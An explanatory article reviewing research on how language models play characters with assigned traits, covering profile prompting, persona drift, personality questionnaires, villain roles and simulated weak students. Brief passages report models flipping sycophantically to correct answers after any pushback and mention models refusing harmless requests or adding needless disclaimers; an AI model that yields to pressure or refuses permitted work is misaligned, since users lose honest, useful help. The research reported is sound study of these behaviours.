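# How language-model characters are kept consistent with an assigned skill level or personality

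## What it means for a model to stay in character

A large language model is a program that continues text. With suitable instructions, it can continue a conversation in the voice of almost anyone, and developers use this to make game characters, companions and simulated pupils for trainee teachers. A model's character is the person it plays, real or invented. The character's traits are the properties it should show, such as a skill level, a temper or a way of speaking. A model stays in character when it shows those traits from the first reply and keeps them until the story gives a reason for change.

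Models often break character in their first reply. *MathVC* (Yue, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual classroom where a middle-school student can discuss mathematics problems with three simulated classmates. The prompt described one of them, Alice, as a sixth-grader whose mathematics skill was "Bad". A typical problem asks how much soup a stallholder should buy, and a real pupil at that level might well answer 12.5 bottles, forgetting that bottles are sold whole. Given only a written description of the character, the model tended to produce a nearly perfect solution straight away, and in a sample conversation Alice made no mistakes.

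That model was GPT-4o, but newer ones do the same. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) asked six models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian child of 10 or 11, and told them that the child might not always answer correctly. GPT-5.4 got 97.4% of the questions right and Gemini-3.7-Flash got 98.5%, while real pupils in grades four to six averaged 68.7%.

### How a model plays a character

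Before a conversation starts, the developer writes a system prompt, a block of text that the user normally does not see. The developer uses it to assign the model a part, and usually includes a profile, which is a written description of the character's traits, history and manner. Alice's profile had four entries: name, gender, school grade and skill at mathematics. *Codifying Character Logic in Role-Playing* (Peng and Shang, 2025) uses profiles taken from fan-written encyclopedias of novels, comics and television series, and these run to about a thousand words for a main character.

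The user's first message follows, the model produces a reply, and the program adds both to the text. For the next reply the model processes everything again, system prompt, profile and dialogue history together. In slightly simplified form, Peng and Shang write this as

r = LLM(s | P, I)

where s is the scene or conversation so far, P the profile, I a general instruction to role-play, and r the reply. Using the formula as it stands, with no further machinery, is profile prompting. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, call it the predominant approach and put its appeal down to the fact that it is simple, works and needs no training.

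*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains that an opening description affects a character's later behaviour because the model generates a likely continuation of the text so far. If the text opens by describing a bad-tempered innkeeper, the innkeeper's next line is likely to be bad-tempered. But the model has not settled on a particular innkeeper. The paper compares this to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have an object in mind. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A character is similarly unsettled, and as the conversation grows, what the characters say can extend or overwrite the short profile.

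Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing the raw model, before developers train it to be an assistant. Most people use models that have had this training, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that it selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a model learns to simulate. Developers want the Assistant to be knowledgeable and obliging, unlike a weak pupil or a surly shopkeeper. In *The Oscars of AI Theater*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the extreme example of a model playing the user's enemy, a role it plays worse the more helpful it is.

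### Kinds of trait

Four kinds of trait come up again and again, and a test that suits one of them can miss the others entirely.

Knowledge covers what the character knows, does not know and wrongly believes. A third-grader may think that subtraction means taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 63 for 82 − 25. To test for this, a researcher needs problems where the false belief changes the answer, and must check that the model gives the wrong answer the belief produces (63) rather than an unrelated one such as 53. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, ask for the same error on every problem where the misconception applies, and for behaviour at the pupil's assumed level everywhere else.

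A character's skill level is how often it answers correctly, so no single answer can show whether the model has the level right. A child who gets two-thirds of her questions right, for example, will still give many correct answers. The tester needs to ask many questions and preferably compare the model's results with those of real people.

A character's personality shows in what it does when the situation leaves a choice, such as whether a surly shopkeeper helps a lost customer. These choices have no correct answer, so the tester has to compare them with something outside the conversation: the character's profile, its score on a personality test, or what it did in the original story.

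Style is probably the easiest trait for a model to produce and the easiest to mistake for the rest of the character. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells a model it is a British nobleman and should answer elegantly. Such prompts produce the right surface style, but a stable personality and consistent behaviour remain hard to guarantee. Style is visible in the text, though it may take many turns to slip. In a case from *PersonaArena* (2026), a character named Henry Long was supposed to have a practical tone, but by the tenth round he was remarking on a room's "calibrated rhythm".

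*StudentSim* (2026) reviews research in which instructors found simulated pupils too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language, none of which a mathematics test would have detected.

### Initial mismatch, drift and legitimate change

Alice's flawless arithmetic is an initial mismatch, meaning that the model fails to show an assigned trait from the first turn. Drift occurs when the model moves away from its assigned traits as the conversation goes on, with no cause in the story. When grading conversations, *DynSess* (2026) deducts points if a character fits its profile early on and then slides into "a generic AI tone". *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) gives the lowest score for a clear break within the character's first three turns and a middling score for drift late in the session. Suggested causes of drift include the system prompt's shrinking weight as the text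 grows and the model's trained habit of being agreeable, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026).

A slip late in a conversation is not necessarily drift, since the same question might have produced it at the start. *Too Smart for Its Own Good* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) tests this using moments when a simulated pupil, talking to a real teacher, showed more ability than its profile allowed. The researchers gave models the teacher's last question again, first alone and then with the earlier conversation in three different forms. On a subtraction task, GPT-5.3-chat slipped again 61.7% of the time with the question alone and between 70% and 90% of the time with the conversation. On a science task, the figures were 21.6% and between 33% and 47%.

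Because Xu and colleagues picked moments where a pupil had already slipped, these rates do not measure how often simulated pupils slip in general. They suggest that much of the trouble in subtraction did not depend on the conversation, whereas in science the conversation added a good deal to it.

Some change is correct. In the full version of MathVC, Alice makes a calculation error, a classmate explains it, and she revises her plan. A pupil who clung to her mistake through a good explanation would be a poor imitation of a child. So would one who dropped it at the first frown, and this is the failure that Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving*, set out to measure. Suppose a pupil adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms separately. The teacher can respond in one of three ways:

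- Targeted feedback addresses the real misconception, for example by saying that the fractions need a common denominator.
- Misaligned feedback addresses some other plausible misconception, for example by telling the pupil to think about multiplication.
- Generic feedback says only that the answer is wrong.

A believable pupil should move to the right answer mostly after targeted feedback. Do and colleagues turn this into a Selective Flip Score:

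SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

Here F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the simulated pupil switches to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A score near 1 means that the pupil switches after targeted feedback but rarely after the other two kinds, and a score near 0 means that the content of the feedback has little effect on whether it switches. On one set of arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B switched in 91%, 89% and 73% of cases, for a score of 0.10. Qwen3-4B scored 0.01. All seven models that Do and colleagues tested scored near 0 under plain prompting.

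The test is harsher than it looks because the prompt gave each model the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the model had to work out what the pupil was supposed to believe. Models might stay in character better with a fuller profile. Still, Qwen3-4B gave the right answer nine times in ten after being told only "that's not correct, try again", which a real child would not usually do.

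Whether a change is legitimate also depends on what the developer asked for. The profiles that Xu and colleagues studied required the simulated pupil to keep its misconceptions throughout, so that teachers could practise working with those misconceptions. A pupil that learned from the lesson therefore counted as a failure, though Do and colleagues would have counted it as a success. Yuan and colleagues want every developer of a simulated pupil to declare beforehand what the pupil can draw on, where its errors come from, and whether and how its knowledge changes with teaching. Without such a statement, a reader can't tell from a transcript whether the pupil has learned as intended or drifted out of character.

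The same problem occurs in fiction. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PHASE-Tree*, use the example of Chandler Bing from the television series *Friends*, who begins terrified of commitment and ends as a trusting husband. If a model has him joke about commitment in a scene set during his marriage, it captures his voice but portrays him as he was earlier in the series. Tang and colleagues call this a stale-state failure. To address it, *PHASE-Tree* updates traits at different rates. Name and backstory never change, mood can change with every scene, and a relationship can change after one decisive event. Personality and speaking style change only when evidence has built up over at least 16 episodes. Tang and colleagues set these thresholds by hand, based on a sense of how stories are paced, so the exact numbers deserve less weight than the idea.

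### Two families of method

Developers have two broad ways to keep a model in character. The first leaves the model unchanged and adds structure to the prompt or the surrounding program. The developer might organise the profile better, keep a symbolic record of what the character believes, add a planner that decides who speaks next, write code that works out what the character would do in a given scene, or have the model check a draft before it replies. *Deriving Character Logic from Storyline as Codified Decision Trees*, a 2026 paper on the code-writing approach, divides these methods into static ones, which give the model the same profile every time, and dynamic ones, which select or compute what the model gets for each scene.

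The second family is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on material that teaches it to play characters. This changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets. *Character-LLM* (2023) and RoleLLM, from the same year, are early examples. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys both families and rates both as highly effective, with different drawbacks. Fine-tuning requires the developer to prepare data and train again for each new character. Prompting works immediately for a new character, but the profile uses up part of the limited text that a model can process, and the developer pays for that text at every reply. Developers can also combine the two by giving a fine-tuned model a profile.

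Conversations among schoolchildren are private and scarce, so some developers, such as Yue and colleagues with MathVC, have had to build simulators without any training. Developers who have records of real learners can train on them. *StudentSim* fits each simulator to one learner's data and then scores it on held-out records from the same learner.

### Four common measures

**Personality questionnaires.** The tester asks the model, in character, to agree or disagree with statements from a psychological questionnaire designed for people, then compares the scores with the personality in the profile. The test takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it measures how the character describes itself, which may differ from how it behaves. A model playing a surly man may agree that he is often rude, then give a stranger courteous and detailed directions two turns later.

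An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the conversation and grades it against written criteria, often from 1 to 5. Studies so far have found middling agreement between these judges and people. Tang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4.1, with human ratings of 200 responses and found a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues used four judges and accepted a verdict only when at least three agreed, which excluded the most disputed cases. People who reviewed about 200 of the accepted verdicts agreed with 81% of them.

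Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Peng and Shang used it to score how closely a model's predictions match a character's behavior. They took 5,141 scenes from existing stories, had a model predict what a character would do next, and compared the prediction with what the character did in the original. A prediction scores 100 if the original action entails it, 50 if the two are neutral and 0 if they conflict. In one scene, the comic-book hero Jotaro is trapped underwater. The model predicted that he would punch his way out, but in the story he blinds his enemy with a precise strike, so the prediction conflicts with the original. A language model also does the scoring, and in hand checks people agreed with 89% to 92% of its classifications, depending on the category.

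The scale is coarse, since a vivid reply and a dull one score the same if both follow from the original. Scores are also high even without a profile, averaging about 64 on main characters, partly because a model can often guess from the scene what anyone would do. A gain of three or four points therefore means more than it seems to.

A tester can check whether a model stays at its assigned level by comparing its share of correct answers with that of people at that level, as Balog and Bakken did with their reading test. Real pupils differ from one another, so Balog and Bakken also measured the distance between the spread of simulated scores and the spread of real ones, with 0 meaning identical. The distance was 0.006 for a second group of real pupils, 0.634 to 0.773 for the six models, and 0.518 for random guessing. Guessing was therefore closer to the children's scores than any model was,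 although it doesn't simulate how a ten-year-old reads. For this reason, the tester also has to check which questions the simulated pupil gets wrong, and how.

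## Describing a personality in the prompt

A developer who wants a surly shopkeeper can write in the profile that he is surly. Researchers who study such descriptions mostly use the Big Five, a set of broad traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood). The shopkeeper would be low in agreeableness. Once the trait is in the prompt, a researcher can check whether the character reports it in a questionnaire and whether it acts that way.

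### From adjectives to questionnaire scores

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts built from 104 adjectives that mark the low or high end of a trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. Adding words like "a bit", "very" and "extremely" gives nine levels of each trait. At the lowest level of agreeableness, for example, the character is described as extremely uncooperative.

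The researchers added to this description a short biography, with details such as "I like to remodel homes", and one statement from a 300-item personality questionnaire. The model rated the statement on a five-point scale, and they recorded the rating it gave the highest probability. Each statement went into a separate prompt so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. With five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies, each model completed the questionnaire 2,250 times.

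The scores followed the prompts closely. For eleven of the twelve models, the rank correlation between the level in the prompt and the questionnaire score averaged at least 0.80, where 1 would mean that a higher level always brought a higher score. The models differed more in how much their scores changed. Ideally, a score would rise from 1 at the lowest level to 5 at the highest, a change of 4 points. The change was 3.67 points for Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, and 0.78 for the much smaller Mistral 7B Instruct.

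Setting all five traits at once was harder. When the prompt set only agreeableness, Flan-PaLM 8B's score for it went from 2.37 to 4.12. When the prompt set all five traits, the score went only from 2.88 to 3.52. The best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, still moved each trait by at least 2.5 points on average. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the small models' results may not apply to small models today.

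### Whether behaviour follows

Serapio-García and colleagues also had four of the models write social media posts under the same prompts, and used a separate program to estimate the writer's personality from the text. The level in the prompt correlated with the estimates at 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. Questionnaire scores correlated with the estimates at 0.67, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of real people.

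The comparison with people favors the models, because the same description shaped both their questionnaire answers and their posts. Personality in posts is also largely a matter of word choice. When Flan-PaLM 540B was prompted for extreme neuroticism, its most frequent words included "hate", "depressed" and "nervous". The abstract of the journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, makes the narrower claim that the style of a model's responses can mimic human traits.

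Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave the characters decisions to make. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with two kinds of description. One described an agreeable character. Agreeable people tend to give way to others, so the researchers had the model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the dilemma again with a user taking the opposite view, and counted how often it switched. The other described a character with strong self-control. People with strong self-control tend to take fewer risks, so the researchers had the model choose how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards brought rewards and bad ones brought penalties.

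Han and colleagues then worked backwards, asking how well each score revealed whether the description was in the prompt at all. Leaving out some control variables, the calculation for a single score is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + βx

where p is the probability that the prompt contained the description, x is the score in standard deviations, and a is a constant. If β is near 0, the score reveals almost nothing. For agreeableness on the questionnaire β was 3.95, so a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by about 52. For switching sides in the moral dilemmas β was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03.

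The researchers tried three ways of wording each description. For switching sides, β ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and at least one wording had a statistically significant effect, though it was small compared with the effect on the questionnaire. For the card game, β ranged from −0.14 to 0.20, and no wording had a significant effect. The descriptions also affected other traits. The self-control description went with lower scores for openness and agreeableness, and it raised conscientiousness even more clearly than self-control.

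One good reason not to read too much into this is that the Big Five are so broad that they predict particular actions only weakly, even in people. Several of the same researchers make this point in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the correlation between a trait and a behaviour in people is usually no more than about 0.20. An agreeable character may therefore hold its position in a moral dilemma, as agreeable people sometimes do.

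That second paper also has evidence that a prompt can change behaviour. Its simulated agents had to forage for food with a predator nearby, and their prompts contained personality statements at different levels. The researchers measured each group's attitude to risk with a single number, where 1 meant that the agents went by expected payoff alone. This number rose with the level in the prompt. The rank correlation was 0.92 to 0.93 for two sets of statements, one of which described the disposition directly, and 0.88 for statements in the style of the Big Five. But the Big Five statements moved the number only between 0.07 and 0.92, while the other two sets covered 0.00 to 1.35. The Big Five statements also had an unintended effect on how the agents learned. A developer who wants a cautious character will therefore probably get better results by describing how the character treats danger than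 by calling the character neurotic.

How clearly a character shows its assigned personality also depends on the situation. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) compared characters with high and low levels of each trait in four kinds of conversation. A program that classifies personality from text could tell them apart most easily in icebreaker chat. The difference between high and low was smaller in a negotiation and in a survival exercise, where the characters had a goal to pursue. The classifier ignored context, which may partly explain why the results varied.

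Another possible explanation for the gap between answers and actions is that questionnaires written for people suit language models badly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 questions about habits that models have, such as refusing harmless requests or adding needless disclaimers. None of the 25 models was playing a character. Their answers correlated at only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of the models' replies to ordinary requests. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) found a similarly weak link, averaging 0.11, between Big Five questionnaire scores and how agents behaved during tasks.

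Contreras also found that relying only on LLM judges can make a questionnaire seem to work when human ratings suggest otherwise. On one trait, roughly how well a model adapts to the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. In role-play, a questionnaire can confirm little more than that the model has taken in its description.

### Famous characters, invented characters and villains

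*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a fictional character's profile matter. The paper's earlier title, *Fame Fades, Nature Remains*, summarizes the result. The researchers described 211 characters using one template with 28 fields, covering personal details, personality, relationships, motivations and abilities. They took 109 characters from well-known films, dramas and animations, and language models invented the other 102. The researchers also had a model rewrite every profile as ordinary prose with the same content.

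Five models played the characters in two existing tests, with GPT-4o as the judge. PersonaGym is an interview scored out of 5. CoSER is an 18-turn scene among three characters, in which average scores mostly fell between 20 and 45.

Whether a character was famous or invented made little difference. In interviews, the two groups scored within 0.07 of each other. In scenes, invented characters scored slightly higher, but the difference was statistically significant for only one model. The format of the profile also made little difference. Interview scores again differed by no more than 0.07, and in scenes one model scored 2.5 points higher with the template while another scored 1.5 points higher with prose.

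The character's morality made a large difference. All five models played immoral characters worse, scoring 0.20 to 0.35 lower in interviews. DeepSeek-v3.2 averaged 44.8 in scenes with at most one immoral character and 35.6 in scenes with two or three. The interview result is open to doubt because PersonaGym partly scores models on avoiding toxic language, so a model could lose points for playing a villain convincingly. But CoSER doesn't score this, and every model showed the gap there too.

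The researchers also rewrote moral characters' profiles to make the characters immoral, which lowered two models' scores in the scenes by about 20 points each. Rewriting immoral characters as moral raised the two models' scores by only 2 to 3.5 points. If immorality alone were responsible, the two changes should be closer in size. Perhaps the rewriting itself also lowered scores, for instance by giving a character aims that no longer suited the rest of the profile.

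To find out which attributes caused the problem, Jun and colleagues labelled individual fields as moral or immoral and measured how scores fell as more characters in a scene had the immoral version. Scores held up fairly well for personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. They fell most for morality and goals, with abilities and relationships in between. Models can apparently portray a villain's personality more easily than his goals.

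The training that turns a raw model into an assistant seems to be part of the cause. Jun and colleagues compared two versions of the model OLMo, from before and after a stage of training on preferred replies. This stage raised the overall scores of both moral and immoral characters, but widened the gap between them from 4.5 points to 7.6. The part of the score that measures faithfulness to the profile rose slightly for moral characters, from 15.9 to 16.7, but fell from 13.4 to 7.0 for immoral ones.

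Jun and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining. At each step in writing a reply, a model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a score. Their program runs the model twice at each step, once with the full profile and once with a version that leaves out the immoral fields, and then combines the scores:

z = z_full + α(z_full − z_clean)

The difference in brackets shows how much the immoral fields favour a word, and α, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much extra weight that difference gets. The method raised the small model Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score for immoral characters from 6.4 to 14.4, slightly above its score for moral ones. The overall gap shrank less, from 6.0 points to 4.5, because moral characters gained slightly more than immoral ones on the other two parts of the score. The method requires extra computation and access to the model's word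 scores, which companies selling closed models often do not provide.

### Taking away the character's name

Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested how far models rely on what they learned about a character in training. Unlike Jun and colleagues, who compared different characters, they compared the same characters with and without their names. They replaced the name with a placeholder throughout the prompt and put it back in the reply before grading.

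One test used CharacterEval, a set of Chinese dialogues in which a model trained for grading gives scores from 1 to 5. Without names, GPT-4o's score for consistency with the character fell from 2.88 to 2.79, and the largest fall was in how the character behaved, from 2.84 to 2.61. Gemini 2.0 Flash's consistency score fell by only 0.02, and Llama 3.1 405B's did not fall. On a second benchmark, RoleAgentBench, an LLM judge compared pairs of replies and more often preferred the one written with the name.

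These losses are small for a test meant to show that models rely on famous names, but the test may understate that reliance because Peng and Chen hid only the name of the character the model was playing. In their own example, a profile of Harry Potter still says that his friends include Ron and Hermione, so a model could probably recognize him without his name.

The researchers then added a personality type to the nameless profiles. To find the type, they had the model take a 60-question test in character. The test was based on the Myers-Briggs system, which sorts people into 16 types with four-letter labels such as INTJ. Adding the label and its definition to the prompt raised GPT-4o's consistency score from 2.80 to 2.98. Gemini's score rose by 0.03, which was not statistically significant, and Llama's fell by 0.01. On RoleAgentBench, replies written with the personality information won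 more often than they lost.

GPT-4o's gain of 0.17 is larger than the 0.09 it lost when the names were removed, but the two figures come from different sets of characters. The second experiment used only those with an entry on a fan website where people vote on characters' types. The model's own label helped even though the model inferred it from the profile, so it added no new facts. The fans' labels helped GPT-4o somewhat less. Spelling out what a list of facts implies about someone's personality may be useful in itself, at least for some models.

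### Helping the model find the right part of the profile

A long profile raises a further problem, which is that only a little of it matters at any moment. Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, treat the profile as the character's long-term memory and the recent conversation as its short-term memory. They built a benchmark from 16 English and Chinese novels to test four abilities:

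- Anchoring means acting on the profile rather than on associations with a famous name. The test replaces names with aliases and checks whether the character still behaves the same way.
- Selecting means using the part of the profile that suits the conversation. The test removes the relevant part, or replaces it with its opposite, and checks that the reply changes.
- Bounding means keeping to what the character could know. The test asks about events later in the story or things outside its world.
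- Enacting means turning all of this into a natural and coherent reply.

GPT-4.1-mini scores each ability on a ten-point scale, and the researchers adjusted its scores to match human ratings of 800 sample replies. In every test, the model being tested adds one reply to a prewritten conversation, so the tests cannot detect change over many turns.

The MRPrompt method has two parts. The first is a structured profile containing a summary, the core traits and a set of recurring situations. For each situation, the profile records what the character feels, thinks and does, when in the story this applies, and which phrases in a conversation should trigger it. Tom Sawyer's profile, for instance, includes the scene where he whitewashes his aunt's fence. He resents the job at first, then boasts about it until other boys trade him small treasures for a turn. The model should use this entry when someone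 in a conversation gives Tom a dull chore.

The second part is a set of instructions based on acting teacher Konstantin Stanislavski's "magic if", in which an actor asks what he would do if he were this person in this situation. The model should keep to the core traits, look for cues in the conversation, pick the matching situation, check what the character can know at that point, and then reply. The whole profile is in the prompt, so there is no database or search program, and nothing outside the model checks that it has followed the steps.

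Wang and colleagues compared MRPrompt with an ordinary narrative profile. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B and two much larger models.

| Model and profile | Average | Anchoring | Selecting | Bounding | Enacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, narrative | 7.95 | 8.07 | 8.42 | 7.84 | 7.45 |
| Qwen3-8B, MRPrompt | 8.12 | 8.43 | 8.44 | 7.85 | 7.76 |
| Qwen3-Max, narrative | 8.08 | 8.31 | 8.41 | 7.89 | 7.73 |
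| Qwen3-Max, MRPrompt | 8.07 | 8.33 | 8.22 | 8.02 | 7.73 |
| GLM-4.7, narrative | 8.11 | 8.31 | 8.60 | 7.87 | 7.65 |
| GLM-4.7, MRPrompt | 8.13 | 8.34 | 8.54 | 7.91 | 7.75 |

With MRPrompt, the small model scored about as well as the large ones did with a narrative profile. The averages differ by 0.04 or less and each comes from a single run, so the results don't establish that the small model did better. The large models gained almost nothing from MRPrompt, but all seven small models in the study improved. Llama-3.2-3B gained the most, going from 7.11 to 7.61.

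Wang and colleagues say that the largest gains came in selecting and bounding, the abilities that the structured profile should help most. But in the table, Qwen3-8B's scores for selecting and bounding barely changed, and nearly all its improvement was in anchoring and enacting. Its score for picking the right situation fell from 8.03 to 7.56 in English and rose from 8.60 to 8.99 in Chinese. So MRPrompt seems to help small models, but perhaps not by improving their recall of the right facts.

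The researchers also tested each part separately on two small models. On Qwen3-4B, the instructions alone raised the average from 7.85 to 7.93, the structured profile alone raised it to 7.97, and both together raised it to 8.07. On GLM-4-9B-Chat, the instructions alone added 0.01 and the structured profile alone added 0.18.

MRPrompt's profile includes information that an ordinary one leaves out, such as when a behaviour applies and what should trigger it, and this is a more likely source of the gain than the layout. A simpler card with labelled fields, which Wang and colleagues also tested, did no better than the narrative on Qwen3-8B, averaging 7.91. This explanation would fit Jun and colleagues' finding that format hardly matters, because their two formats contained the same information.

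## Why a capable model struggles to play a weak student

A developer can describe in a detailed profile how Tom Sawyer treats a dull chore. For a weak pupil, the developer has to describe what the pupil does not know, but the description does not remove that knowledge from the model. Yuan and colleagues call this the competence paradox: developers train models to be broadly capable, then ask them to show partial knowledge and make the mistakes that go with it.

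### Asking for a skill level

The simplest approach is to put the skill level in the prompt as a number. In *Using LLMs to Simulate Students' Responses to Exam Questions* (2024), Benedetto and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a level from 1 to 5 and asked it to pick the answer a student at that level would choose. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 0.92 with no level in the prompt and 0.90 at the highest level, and that trivial rewording of the prompt could disrupt the results.

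An and colleagues read these two figures as a sign that prompting compresses behaviour towards the top of the scale, but a level-5 student should do well anyway, so the claim needs testing at the bottom of the scale. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. They reran the prompt on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, alongside several others, using 377 algebra questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of their simulated students.

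| Prompt | Near-expert | Average | Struggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill level from 1 to 5 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 89.7 |
| Description of the student | 100 | 99.7 | 96.8 |
| Description and two worked examples | 100 | 99.7 | 96.6 |
| Description and step-by-step reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| List of skills, model plays the student | 100 | 99.7 | 96.8 |
| List of skills, model plays a teacher predicting the student's answer | 100 | 89.4 | 86.5 |

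The description of the struggling student included low mastery of most algebra concepts, but the model still missed only 12 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini changed even less, scoring between 99.2% and 99.7% for every student described. Asking the model to predict the student's answer, rather than answer as the student, worked best, but the simulated struggling student still got nearly seven in eight questions right.

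A measure of ordering can hide this failure. Benedetto and colleagues used one that correlates the accuracies with an ideal, evenly spaced line and subtracts a penalty when a weaker student does better than a stronger one. The plain description scores 0.90 out of a possible 1 because its three accuracies are in the right order. The measure does not account for their range, which is only three points.

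Comparisons with real students show the same difficulty. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025), Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar took 489 questions from an American national test for grades 4, 8 and 12. They placed 11 models on the same scale as real students using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty together. Telling a model to answer at a given grade level changed its performance, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average student across both subjects and all grades. Benedetto's later paper with Thuy and colleagues, *Simulating Student Interactions for Virtual Pretesting with In-Context Learning*, reports that role-play by skill level had matched real students' response patterns only to a limited extent. It gives the model examples to learn from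 in the prompt.

### Keeping some skills and suppressing others

A single skill level doesn't specify which questions the student should miss. In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) instead describe each student with a list of ones and zeros, one digit for each skill. The fourth-grade skills are measurement, whole numbers, fractions and early algebra, so the list 1, 0, 0, 1 describes a student who has measurement and early algebra but lacks the other two. These four skills allow 16 possible students, and the three skills used for fifth grade allow eight.

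They tested models from the Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o families on 100 multiple-choice questions per grade. Every prompt named the skills that the pupil had and lacked. One version then told the model to answer correctly where the pupil had the skill and to make consistent mistakes where the pupil lacked it. Another gave examples of right and wrong answers instead, and a hybrid version did both. The researchers measured the distance between the pupil they had asked for and the pupil they got:

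error = √( (1/K) Σ (kᵢ − aᵢ)² )

Here K is the number of skills, kᵢ is 1 if the pupil should have skill i and 0 if not, and aᵢ is the share of questions on that skill the model answered correctly. An error of 0 means a perfect match. A model that got half the questions right in every skill, whatever the prompt, would have an error of 0.5.

With instructions alone or examples alone, the error was between 0.46 and 0.59, about the same as for that indifferent model. With both, it fell to 0.08 in fourth grade and 0.12 in fifth. These averages understate the error for some of the mixed pupils. When Claude played the pupil described above, it scored 0.85 and 0.79 on the two skills it should have kept, and those two shortfalls alone produce an error of about 0.13.

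Claude suppressed skills best. On skills that the pupil lacked, its accuracy fell to 7.6% of its normal level in fourth grade and 16.2% in fifth, while its accuracy on other skills stayed near normal. DeepSeek and GPT-4o suppressed skills less completely. GPT-4o, for example, still got 38% of fourth-grade fraction questions right when it was supposed to lack that skill.

It is doubtful that Claude's pupil is the more realistic one. Each question had four options, so a child who knew nothing about fractions and guessed would get about a quarter of them right, but Claude got none right in fourth grade. A misconception could lead a child to a wrong option every time, but the prompts did not specify any. Claude may have worked out the right answer and avoided it, which the benchmark rewards because its target for a missing skill is zero. Apartsin and colleagues treat control over answers as a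 first step and do not claim to have built a realistic pupil.

### Simulated programmers and real ones

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Imperfection*, compared each simulated student with the real student it represented. The data covered 100 students learning Python programming, each of whom had attempted 50 tasks. OpenAI's o1-mini model graded the programs from 1 to 5 for correctness, and each student's cognitive score was their average grade over ten tasks. These scores ranged from 2.7 to 4.8.

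For 15 of the students, the researchers told a model to act as a student with that score and write programs for the same tasks, then graded its programs the same way. The simulated students' programs were consistently too correct, and almost none of the simulated students performed like the weaker real ones.

The prompt described the student only by a number and a statement that higher numbers meant better students, so the model could not tell how many mistakes a student rated 3.2 should make, or which ones. Wu and colleagues therefore also built a map of each student's knowledge from 40 earlier tasks, recording which concepts the student had handled well or badly. For a new task, the model used the relevant part of the map and a similar old program to predict whether the student would succeed and what would go wrong, and then wrote the program.

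GPT-4o correctly predicted success or failure 94% of the time, compared with 44% when it was given only the student's level. The other models gained less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 42% to 65%, and GPT-3.5 from 54% to 56%. Weak students were still harder to imitate than strong ones because, according to Wu and colleagues, it is easier to produce a correct program than a believable version of one person's mistakes.

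### Proposed causes

Researchers offer several explanations for the paradox, with very different amounts of evidence behind them.

Wu and colleagues say the problem "likely" comes from training models to give accurate and helpful solutions. This is conjecture, since they did not compare a model before and after such training. Jun and colleagues made that comparison for models playing villains and found that one stage of training widened the gap between moral and immoral characters. Repeating the experiment with weak students would directly test Wu and colleagues' explanation.

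Yuan and colleagues point out that developers train models to correct themselves, which would lead a model to fix a mistake that the student should leave in. The evidence for this is indirect. In tests by An and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning removed all 12 of the struggling student's errors. But 12 questions is a small sample, and reasoning in steps can raise accuracy even when there is no error to correct.

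Yuan and colleagues argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge still shapes its reasoning when the prompt describes a novice. They call this prior-knowledge entanglement and consider it irreducible, but they ran no experiment. Results from Apartsin and colleagues suggest a limit to the argument. Claude could miss nearly every question in a chosen skill, so knowing the answer evidently does not force a model to give it. The knowledge might still affect which wrong answer the model picks and how it explains it, and a test that only marks answers right or wrong would not detect this.

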